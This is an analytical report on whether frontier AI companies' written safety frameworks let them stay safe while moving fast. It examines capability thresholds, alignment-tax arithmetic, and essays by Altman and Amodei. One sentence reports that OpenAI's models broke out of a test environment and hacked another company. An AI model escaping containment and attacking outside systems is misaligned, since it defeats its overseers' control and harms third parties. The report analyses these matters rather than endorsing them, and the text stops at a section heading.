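# AI developers' claim that written safety frameworks make safety and rapid progress compatible

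## The claim, and what it means for a safeguard to slow a company down

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Most are large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and then from practice at tasks. They can answer questions, write software and carry out long pieces of work on a computer. A few companies build frontier models, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Since 2023 these companies have published safety frameworks, documents that set out which dangerous abilities a company tests its models for and what it will do if a model has them.

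Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, have argued that developers can follow rigorous safeguards while building and releasing powerful AI, and still make rapid, beneficial progress or even speed it up. This report calls that the compatibility claim. A safeguard here means any measure meant to reduce harm from a model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, protection of the model's files against theft, a test before release, or a delay. By autumn 2026 both men were also saying that AI progress needs pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth in capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. That is in tension with the earlier claim, so it matters exactly what they claimed and what would count as evidence for it.

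### From test to threshold to safeguard

Twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. The usual concerns are help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Nine frameworks include conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Companies began publishing frameworks voluntarily, but a California law, SB 53, now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one. The law leaves developers to define the thresholds.

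Most frameworks are built around if-then commitments, which are promises to apply a given safeguard, or to stop, if a model reaches a given threshold. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through one in detail, based on the fear that a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and very few of them would want to use it to kill, but a model that had it would make it available to anyone with an account.

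The company first sets a threshold for how much a model could help a college-educated person who has no specialist experience but has perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say above 10%, of making and releasing a weapon of catastrophic power.

Next it needs a test of whether a model is near that threshold. The ideal experiment would give the model to a group of such novices, give a control group only textbooks and a search engine, and count how many in each group produce a weapon. Since that is impossible to run, researchers can instead have volunteers do comparable laboratory work with a harmless organism, but this is slow and expensive. Mostly they use question sets in biology and chemistry. The questions are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably safe, but one that passes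 may or may not be dangerous. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick tests, and that laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. One way to handle this uncertainty is to have the promise take effect early, when the threshold looks near or when, as in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed it.

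Past the threshold, the company may offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from extracting the advice. In practice that means training the model to refuse, running automatic filters over requests and answers, and having a "red team" of friendly attackers try to get past both. The company must also guard the weights, the file of numbers that training produces, because anyone who has them can remove the refusals. If it can't yet do these things, it should not release the model or even store it, which probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

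This last condition can bring safety and speed into conflict. Anthropic's 2023 framework implied such a pause, a promise the company withdrew in 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for halting development at its highest risk rating, Critical, until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

### Three versions of the claim

People who argue about whether safety and rapid progress are compatible are often arguing about different things. In August 2026 David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that a regulator for AI would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and handicap the United States against China. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that restaurants face plenty of regulation and San Francisco still has more than 3,000. That is a fair answer to anyone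 who thinks rules destroy an industry, but it doesn't address the complaint about queues.

Kahn's restaurant example supports the most modest version of the compatibility claim, that a careful company can still succeed. Amodei told TIME, in *Dario Amodei*, that Anthropic had tried to make its commitment to safety "a positive, rather than something that hurts us". His idea of a "race to the top", in which a responsible company at the frontier leads rivals to copy its safety practices, depends on this version, since rivals have little reason to copy a failing company. Revenue, customers and models that keep up with the competition would be evidence for it, but a company can have all of these and still release everything three months later than it could have.

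A more demanding version says that safeguards cost little time. To check it one needs dates, namely when the model was ready and when its safeguards were, and some account of what else the company gave up. The safety cost, as the term is used here, is the time, money, computing power or usefulness that a company gives up for a safeguard. The established name for much the same thing is the alignment tax, or safety tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry on a forum where AI safety researchers discuss their work, defines that as the extra cost of making an AI system aligned, whether in developer time, computing power or lost performance. (An aligned model is one that behaves as its makers intend.) The essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates three kinds of cost and attaches rough numbers to them:

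- Lost performance, which one can measure by the extra computing power a safer model needs to do equally well. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. Where customers can easily switch supplier, even 10% might be prohibitive.
- The expense of development. Turning OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version that follows instructions, cost perhaps 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3 had.
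- Time to deployment. That same process took about nine months for GPT-3 and later about three, because the team could reuse its data and code.

For safeguards that already exist, the fall from nine months to three supports the version of the claim that says safeguards cause little delay. But the essay warns that methods that work on today's models will stop working on more capable ones, and that the delay will then start over. So a safeguard that causes little delay in one generation of models is weak evidence about the next.

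The strong version holds that safeguards speed up beneficial deployment. Evidence for it has to include a comparison with what would have happened without them, which nobody observes. Anthropic gave one argument for it in September 2023, when it announced that its framework would push the company to solve safety problems "as a way to unlock further scaling". This argument is weaker than it sounds because Anthropic set the limit on scaling itself. Solving the problems quickly lets the company scale sooner than it would if the limit stayed in place, but not sooner than if it had never set one.

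InstructGPT is a better example. In human evaluations, people preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size, so training a model to do as people ask made it more useful as well as better behaved. But this result concerns helpfulness, and the essay notes that it leaves out content restrictions, which may make a model less useful. A third argument is that safeguards prevent accidents that would halt development. Anthropic's comparison of its framework with pre-market testing of cars and aircraft suggests this argument, which can be checked with arithmetic.

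All three versions also need evidence about safety, which discussions of speed often leave out. A company that adds a useless filter and releases on time hasn't shown that safety and speed are compatible. Better evidence would be a record of skilled attackers trying and failing to get past the safeguard, or of real misuse that it stopped. An uneventful release is much weaker evidence, because if an unprotected release carries a 10% chance of disaster, nine in ten will go fine anyway.

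### When a safeguard binds, and four ways it can fail to

A safeguard binds when, without it, the company would have trained or released a model sooner, more widely or with fewer limits. Delay is the most obvious case, but a filter against weapons questions can bind without delaying a launch if it blocks a vaccine researcher's harmless question, an error called a false positive. A clear case of delay came in August 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training and "great cost and delays to frontier research" from meeting new security standards.

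More often, outsiders see a model released on schedule under a framework with strict-sounding rules, and have to work out why the rules didn't delay it.

Perhaps the model never reached the threshold. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that its models' own limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. When a model stays below the threshold, the company runs some tests but doesn't have to apply the safeguards it promised, so nobody learns whether it could have applied them without slowing down.

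The safeguards may have been ready in time, which is the only one of the four explanations that supports the compatibility claim. Anthropic offers as an example the stricter protections it switched on in May 2025, mainly against chemical and biological weapons, which it says it put in place "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". Two things still need checking in any such case: whether the safeguards work and whether the model was late too. Anthropic had said that its security and misuse teams, among others, "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting that standard. If some of those people, or the money for hiring them, would otherwise have gone into finishing the model earlier, the safeguards caused a delay that would not show up in a comparison of when the safeguards and the model were ready.

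A third possibility is that the company loosened the rule before it could slow development. Loosening can be defensible. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, think it better to be honest about such constraints than to retain promises the company won't follow. Both points may be right, but neither supports the claim that safety and rapid progress are compatible. A company that drops a rule to avoid falling behind has conceded that the rule was, at that point, incompatible with keeping pace.

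The company may instead have ignored the rule, which it can do quietly because it usually decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's own view that its old framework gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. To tell whether a model has not reached a threshold or the company has declined to declare it, outsiders need the test results, the date the safeguards started working, and the wording of the rule before and after.

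### An illustration: two months' delay against the risk of an accident

The following numbers are invented to show how the argument from accidents works. Suppose a model is ready for release in month 6. If its safeguards are ready in month 5, they cause no delay, but if they are ready in month 8, they bind, and the company loses two months waiting for them.

Suppose that releasing in month 6 without the safeguards carries a 10% chance of an accident that halts deployment for 24 months. The expected loss is 10% of 24, or 2.4 months. Waiting for the safeguards delays release by only two months, so it is faster on average, and the strong version of the claim is true even though the safeguards delayed the model's release. If the chance of an accident is 5%, the expected loss falls to 1.2 months and waiting is slower. The break-even chance is 2 divided by 24, a little over 8%.

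This assumes that the safeguards remove the risk completely. If they only cut it from 10% to 3%, the two-month wait saves 7% of 24 months, about 1.7, and is no longer worth it in time alone. In general, waiting is faster when

(p − q) × H > d

where p is the chance of an accident without the safeguards, q the chance with them, H the length of the halt and d the delay. Evidence that a safeguard works therefore counts twice, once for safety and once for speed.

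The length of the halt matters as much as its probability. Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, has a much longer halt in mind. Landymore's report, *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster*, cites his point that the loss of the airship Hindenburg destroyed interest in airships altogether. If an AI accident stopped deployment for twenty years, a risk of under 1% would justify the two-month wait. But such a halt would probably fall on the whole industry, whoever caused it. By waiting, a careful company can remove only its own contribution to the risk, and it may lose customers to its rivals in the meantime.

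Watching a single release won't settle the question either. At a 10% risk, a company that doesn't wait avoids an accident nine times in ten and comes out two months ahead. The calculation also counts only time. An accident bad enough to stop deployment for two years would presumably hurt people, which might be a reason to wait even at a 5% risk. But a company that waits for that reason is giving up speed for safety, and the compatibility claim was that companies don't have to.

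Anyone who makes the strong claim about a particular release must therefore estimate the accident risk with and without the safeguards, and how long a halt would last. In practice the developer has to provide these estimates because it has the test results and incident records, but it also stands to gain from an early launch. Current tests can suggest that a model is near a threshold, but they can't distinguish a 5% chance of an accident from a 10% chance, and in this example that difference determines the answer.

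## What Altman and Amodei wrote about safety and speed, 2023 to early 2026

Altman and Amodei set out their views at greatest length in four essays, two each, between February 2023 and January 2026. None of the essays includes an estimate of how likely an accident is with and without safeguards, or of how many months the safeguards take, so they can't settle the strong version of the compatibility claim. Neither man states that version outright, though Altman came closest in the earliest essay. In the latest, Amodei wrote that taking care and staying ahead are in tension.

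### Altman's case for gradual release

OpenAI published Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT came out. Altman uses AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. He wrote that some people in the field thought the risks of such systems were fictitious, but that OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential".

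Altman's main proposal was to release a series of increasingly powerful models and learn from each one. He argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so a company that tried to work out all the dangers in advance would probably prepare for the wrong ones. Real use would show what actually goes wrong while the models were still fairly weak and the mistakes small enough to fix. A company that kept its work private until it had something far more powerful might get only one attempt. Gradual release would also let governments and the public see the technology coming and give them time to adapt and write rules.

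This is the closest any of the four essays comes to the strong version, because it makes early release part of the safety plan. On this reasoning, a company that held back a weak model for a year out of caution might end up less safe, because it would learn little from users and its next model would surprise everyone more.

But "gradual" describes the size of the steps, not how often a company takes them. Suppose a developer releases a slightly better model every three months, but needs six months to discover how people misuse a model and build a defence. By the time each defence is ready, the developer has released two more models. To keep up, it has to learn faster or wait longer between releases. So the argument is a reason to release the first model early and, quite possibly, to delay the next one.

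Continuous deployment also works only for harms that everyone can survive and learn from. Developers can learn from wide use that a model gives bad tax advice, but it would be far too dangerous to learn that way that it can guide someone through releasing a plague. Altman allowed for this, writing that OpenAI would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. He listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that might shift it.

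Altman's second argument was that discussing safety and capabilities research separately is a "false dichotomy", because the two are correlated in many ways. As evidence, he said that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. He also cited InstructGPT and ChatGPT as early examples of models that people can steer more easily, but he didn't say how much making them steerable had cost or how long it had taken.

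If Altman was right that capable models help safety research, safety researchers have a reason to want access to them. But for safety and rapid progress to be compatible, safety work must also help capabilities, or at least not slow them down, and in support of that he asserted only that the two are correlated. He then called for the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to rise. With a fixed number of researchers and chips, the obvious way to raise it is to move some of them off capabilities work.

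In the same essay, Altman wrote that "a slower takeoff is easier to make safe", takeoff being the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He expected that developers would need to coordinate to slow down at critical junctures, and suggested that the most advanced of them might one day agree to limit the growth of the computing power they used for new models. He also wanted public standards for when to stop a training run. OpenAI didn't publish its first safety framework until that December, and these suggestions are the closest the essay comes to one. Altman's later calls for pacing were therefore less of a reversal than they might seem, because in 2023 he already believed that developers would need to slow down at some point, though he didn't say how anyone would recognise when.

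### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The letter quoted Altman's remark about limiting the growth of computing power and followed it with "We agree. That point is now." It had more than a thousand initial signatories, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of AI research, and Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's co-founders.

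The signatories wanted developers to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. If companies wouldn't stop voluntarily, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They also looked forward to a "long AI summer" in which society would enjoy the systems it already had. Their proposal is hard to reconcile with the idea that safeguards take little time, because they thought planning and safety work had fallen behind the race to build bigger models and would catch up only if the race stopped for a while.

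Altman replied in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. If so, the pause would have affected his company little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, declined to sign because he thought the proposed pause was too weak, and called for an indefinite worldwide halt. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, who study the social effects of AI, objected that the letter focused on hypothetical future dangers and neglected harms that companies were already causing.

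The New Atlantis found it novel that technologists were worrying about their own power "before any demonstrable harm has been done", and called this a moral panic from within. That is a weak objection, since the signatories wanted to act before the harm. The same article notes that in May 2023 leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, signed a separate statement warning of a "risk of extinction from AI". They agreed with the letter that the danger might be enormous, but went on training larger models. To justify that, they needed some reason to think that a pause was unnecessary or would make things worse.

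### Two essays about the benefits

Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (2024) is mainly about what AI would make possible, and it doesn't argue that written safety frameworks make safety and rapid progress compatible. Altman argued that deep learning, the technique behind today's models, works and gets predictably better as developers add computing power and data. He wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might be "a few thousand days" away (three thousand days is a little over eight years). VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon, defends AI* quotes his examples of hard problems people might then solve, from fixing the climate to "the discovery of all physics".

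Altman did mention downsides. The one he tied to speed, as heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* reports, was a shortage of computing power. If chips and energy stayed scarce, countries might fight wars over AI, and it might become a tool for rich people. His remedy was to build more. Safety frameworks play no part in the argument, although OpenAI had had one for nine months. Altman shouldn't be credited with any of the three versions here. One could say that the essay assumes the strong version, since it promises vast benefits soon and treats safety as no obstacle, but he didn't argue for that assumption or offer evidence for it.

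In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Amodei responded to people who took him for a pessimist because he talked so much about danger. He wrote that he focused on risks because they were "the only thing standing between us and" a fundamentally good future. He expected market forces to drive the development of AI, and many of its benefits to follow whatever he did, unless the risks derailed everything. But he thought people's actions could greatly change how likely the risks were, so effort spent reducing them would make more of a difference than effort spent promoting the benefits.

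If the premises hold, this is a good argument for putting effort into safety, because the benefits depend on it. But it doesn't establish how long the safety work would take.

In "Machines of Loving Grace," Amodei predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, bringing cures for most cancers and prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease. Those 5 to 10 years begin when "powerful AI" exists, by which he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies. He sets aside the question of when that will be. A company could spend three extra years on safeguards before building such a system without contradicting any of his forecasts, so they aren't evidence about whether safety work slows progress.

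If anything, the premise that risks could derail everything supports delay. In the formula given earlier, a disaster that ended the benefits for good would count as a permanent halt, so even a small reduction in risk would justify a long wait. Someone could share Amodei's premise and still sign the pause letter for roughly this reason.

Resisting this conclusion requires a further premise, which Amodei supplies in his discussion of geopolitics. He wants a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead over authoritarian states by "scaling quickly", securing its supply chain and blocking its adversaries' access to chips. A democracy that moves too slowly might face a dictatorship with better AI. This gives him a safety reason for speed and makes delays from slow safeguards more dangerous, but it has no bearing on whether a company can build its safeguards quickly.

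When Amodei does compare a safety procedure with the pace of progress, his example is clinical trials, which he says slow progress down. He thinks bureaucracy makes them needlessly slow, and that regulators who took nine months to approve mRNA vaccines against COVID should arguably have taken about two. But he attributes much of the slowness to the difficulty of measuring the effects of drugs that barely work, and says that a drug that works very well gets through faster. He concludes that a delay of about a year per drug is still compatible with radical progress over 5 to 10 years.

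This is the right kind of argument for the compatibility claim because it estimates the length of the delay and compares it with the gain. Amodei doesn't attempt a similar argument for AI safeguards, and the drug figures wouldn't apply to them. Many drugs can go through trials at the same time, so a year's wait for each one needn't delay the others. Each frontier model builds on the last, so a year's delay could put a company several models behind. Amodei also doesn't mention Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which was then a year old. The essay argues that the benefits depend on handling the risks, but it doesn't make any of the three versions of the compatibility claim.

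### The accelerationist objection

If AI would cure most diseases within ten years of its arrival, delaying it would mean that more people die. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-founded the web browser company Netscape, had already made this argument in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. He wrote, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and called deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been blocked, "a form of murder". He listed "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names of what he described as a sixty-year campaign against technology. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* connected the manifesto with effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that wants faster AI development and calls its opponents "decels".

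Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, replied by asking who was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine. The signatories of the pause letter wanted to halt only the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, which would have left specialised medical tools alone. But Amodei expects the great speed-up in biology to come from general systems that do everything a biologist does, including designing the experiments, rather than from tools that only analyse data. If he is right, limiting general models would also limit progress in medicine.

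A bigger problem with Andreessen's argument is that he counts the deaths that delay may cause by postponing a cure, but not those it may prevent by averting an accident or an attack. That omission amounts to assuming the risk is zero. He also offers little evidence that safety demands have slowed AI. His main precedent is nuclear power, which he thinks excessive caution stifled. Amodei uses the same example, writing that "regulations or misplaced fears" had reduced nuclear power's impact. Both men therefore think caution can hold back a useful technology, but they disagree about whether AI is dangerous enough to need it.

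In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance raised the same objection at the AI Action Summit in Paris, where he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He argued that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit established companies and would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations" (Roll Call transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He also said that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025), but added that this did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window" (The Daily Signal, *Vance Outlines Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, 2025).

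Vance gave more evidence than Andreessen had, but it concerned laws that aren't about testing AI models for dangerous abilities. He complained about the European Union's Digital Services Act, which makes online platforms police content, and its privacy law, the GDPR. He said the GDPR left small firms with endless compliance costs and that some blocked European users as a result. If he was right, broad regulation can burden small companies. But he was criticizing regulation by governments, so the speech leaves open whether a framework that a company writes for itself would slow it down.

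R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a rejection of regulation based on the precautionary principle, the idea that a technology should be restricted until it is shown to be safe. Amodei, by contrast, called the summit a missed opportunity in a statement and asked for more attention to AI's security risks. He gave a fuller answer in January 2026.

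### Amodei's admission that care takes time

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei complained that AI opportunity, not AI risk, was now driving many political decisions, although the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023. The laws he wanted were limited enough that much of Vance's criticism doesn't apply to them. They would require frontier developers to disclose their safety practices and the problems they found, and the two he supported, in California and New York, exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The exemption addresses the worry about start-ups but doesn't show how much safeguards slow the large companies that must apply them.

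This essay is the only one of the four that refers to a safety framework. Amodei reports that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that AI models might be doubling or tripling a person's chance of success in several areas relevant to making biological weapons. Anthropic therefore released its model Claude Opus 4 under the "Level 3" protections in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which include automatic filters for output related to biological weapons.

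On some models, the filters account for close to 5% of the computing cost of answering users, which Amodei says cuts into Anthropic's profit margins. This figure covers only the cost of running the filters. It seems low for a safeguard against mass death, and it is half the level described as possibly prohibitive in the essay on alignment taxes. Amodei doesn't say how long the filters took to build, or whether Claude Opus 4 would have come out sooner without them.

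Amodei does not treat the filters' 5% cost as negligible either. He fears a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company can save money by removing its filters but all are worse off if they all do. That fear makes sense only if the safeguards put a careful company at some disadvantage, and it fits poorly with his hope that rivals will copy Anthropic in a race to the top. He also says that Anthropic's reports on each new model's abilities and dangers, often hundreds of pages long, take effort that the company could have spent on "pursuing maximal commercial advantage".

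Anthropic's valuation had risen more than sixfold in a year, which Amodei cites in reply to people who told him to stop advocating regulation and export controls because it could bring the company unfavourable treatment. The rise suggests that the advocacy didn't ruin Anthropic, and gives some support to the modest version of the claim, that a careful company can still succeed. But the valuation might have risen even faster without safeguards, so it isn't evidence that they cost the company little, and Amodei doesn't use it that way. He also writes that the science of steering models "can have some commercial benefits", which would help the strong version if he gave an example, but he doesn't. In the same sentence, he warns that the commercial race will make it increasingly hard to focus on the risk of AI systems acting against their makers' wishes.

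Amodei concedes in a footnote that a framework can impose burdens without any benefit. He writes that Anthropic found "over and over again" that it was easy to make its own rules too rigid, by drawing lines that seemed important beforehand and looked silly later. Such a rule may delay a model without making anyone safer.

Near the end of the essay, Amodei writes that taking time to build AI carefully is "in genuine tension with" the need for democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states. This is hard to reconcile with the view that safeguards take little time, and harder still with the view that they save time. Yet he also calls the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if one company held back, others would build the same thing nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would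 carry on. One can read this as his answer to the pause letter, published nearly three years earlier. He is arguing that a pause would fail, which can be true even if careful development is slow.

He proposes to resolve the tension by gaining time through export controls. If democracies refuse to sell advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, he argues, they can hold back its AI by a few years and "spend" that lead on building AI more carefully while staying comfortably ahead. He calls this a path to a "slight moderation" in AI development. The proposal assumes that safeguards take time, since developers would not otherwise need the lead to build them.

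The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found Amodei's essay "entirely consistent with his previous statements and work". That seems right about the risks and about China, but his emphasis on speed changed. In 2024 Amodei wanted a lead over autocracies chiefly for the power it would give democracies, and by 2026 he also wanted it for the extra time it would provide. A company's own safety framework can't provide that time. The plan depends on government controls on chip exports, and on common rules that keep rivals within the democracies from using up the lead by racing each other. Amodei wrote that American policymakers had largely rejected both.

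## Anthropic's "race to the top" and whether a careful company can lead

Amodei's export-control plan depends on governments, but he also thinks one company can make a difference by example. Amodei (2026) explained how this "race to the top" would work in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

The race to the top begins when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, which Amodei calls X. Some job candidates then choose Anthropic over other companies because of X, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always "become much more interested in X". Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compares this process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because nobody has to organise it. Rivals can also adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and he expects detailed public analyses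 of risk to help society oversee the industry.

This is plausible, since a company that keeps losing researchers over X has a reason to adopt X. But the strength of that reason depends on what the company gives up by adopting it. If X costs a rival $10 million a year and prevents the loss of five researchers whom the rival values at $5 million each, the rival will adopt X. If X means releasing its best model four months late, keeping five researchers probably isn't reason enough. The rival may also be able to keep researchers by adopting something that only resembles X, because a job candidate can easily see whether a company has published a safety policy but not whether the policy ever stops anything. If Amodei is right about the mechanism, visible practices that require little sacrifice should spread quickly, and those that require a lot should spread slowly or not at all. He doesn't say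 which practices X has stood for.

### The cost of being in front

Amodei says the race to the top doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He thinks it works to some extent even for a company that isn't leading. It works better for the leader, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A better model from Anthropic gives OpenAI and Google a reason to hurry, which leaves everyone less time for safety work. For the strategy to reduce risk overall, the improvement in rivals' practices has to outweigh the lost time. Amodei believes that Anthropic's record supports the strategy, despite many mistakes.

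Shaya Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until the summer of 2026 and led a research infrastructure team, came to doubt the "race to the top" (Zarkesh 2026, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*). By Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to favour pushing towards AI that improves itself. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier, by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and by giving Chinese developers strong models whose answers they could use to train their own. Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with important precedents in safety and transparency, and with recent sacrifices such as delaying its next big training run.

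According to Zarkesh, the drift happens because people who believe their company is the most responsible one have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can justify compromising on safety to do so. A researcher who resigned in September 2026 described something similar, writing that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would be as responsible (Fortune, 2026). His description is close to an account of the race to the top that Amodei rejects.

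The two accounts suggest that some of the people carrying out the strategy understood it differently from the man who designed it. But people who resign in protest aren't a representative sample of a company's staff, and neither account measures how much Anthropic has sped up AI development.

### What the revenue shows

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier, according to its filing for a planned share sale (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). This is good evidence for the modest version of the compatibility claim, that a careful company can still succeed. The evidence is stronger because Anthropic kept growing after a dispute with the US government. In February, it refused to allow the government unrestricted lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance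 and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Its revenue still grew by about 144% in the second quarter.

None of this shows that caution caused the success, because we don't know how a less careful Anthropic with the same researchers, chips and customers would have done. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers, which a company could adopt without any safety framework. Caution may also have helped, either because businesses prefer a supplier with a reputation for care or because that reputation attracted the researchers who made the models good, as Amodei's account of recruitment suggests. A revenue total can't separate these effects. Amodei also says that Anthropic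 has at many points given up revenue, or a good part of its lead, for its mission. If so, at least some of its caution made it smaller than it could have been.

Growth slowed to about 47% in the third quarter, and Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Blaming safety for that would be just as wrong. Anthropic mainly cited expensive short-term computing contracts, along with $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue growth by about $600 million.

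Safety policy may have contributed slightly to the slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the weak quarter partly to customers disliking several of the company's models and partly to "data retention issues" with another, Claude Fable. Many businesses want zero data retention, meaning the AI company keeps no record of what they send it, which makes it harder for the company to find misuse afterwards. Anthropic decided to drop the arrangement and then reversed the decision, which Zarkesh cites as a case of safety policy giving way to competition. The race to the top depends on the market rewarding caution, but here it seems to have rewarded the less cautious choice.

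A company whose sales grow twelvefold in a year can also afford to turn some customers away, but this gets harder when growth stops or shareholders object. Mowshowitz read the share filing as playing down how much Anthropic would pay for safety. By his reading, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't build self-improving AI, and that any pacing had to apply to the whole industry.

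### What rivals copied

Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, and Amodei has pointed out that it was the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Magic, an American start-up, and Naver, a South Korean internet company, published theirs in mid-2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and Elon Musk's xAI published theirs around February 2025, though xAI's was a draft. Nvidia also published one that year. These are the twelve companies in METR's survey.

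The order in which companies published their frameworks fits Amodei's theory, but the dates suggest that government pressure also played a part. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish frameworks before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Most of the later frameworks came out around that deadline. Anthropic may still deserve some of the credit, because governments could ask for such a document more easily once a company had published one. But that influence would have worked through governments, and it doesn't depend on rivals losing recruits. OpenAI's framework is a better candidate for direct imitation, because it came only three months after Anthropic's and before the Seoul promises. However, the British government had already asked the leading developers to set out their safety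 policies before its own summit in November 2023.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique on LessWrong, CA23 (2026) calls the strategy deeply flawed but grants that Anthropic has probably made some competitors' safety practices better than they would otherwise have been.

Several of the twelve frameworks lack capability thresholds or conditions for halting development, so companies have adopted the documents more widely than these commitments. This is roughly what one would expect if companies copy what is visible and easy to adopt.

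Anthropic's example may also have made it easier for other companies to loosen their rules. In October 2024 Anthropic revised its framework to let it lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a threshold without equivalent protections. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that let it adjust its own requirements in a similar situation. The two companies could have arrived at this independently, since both feared losing to a less careful rival. But if the order of publication is evidence that good practices spread from Anthropic, it is equally good evidence that these exceptions did too.

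There is less sign that rivals imitate Anthropic on public policy. In July 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* described the company as increasingly isolated in nearly every major policy fight, including over military use. Anthropic still supports controls on exporting advanced chips to China, but OpenAI no longer does, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Rivals also don't always wait for Anthropic to go first. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how fast its base models were improving, with no assurance that Anthropic would do the same. Zarkesh calls these figures some of the most closely guarded information at any frontier company.

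### Calvin's charges and Amodei's nine costly decisions

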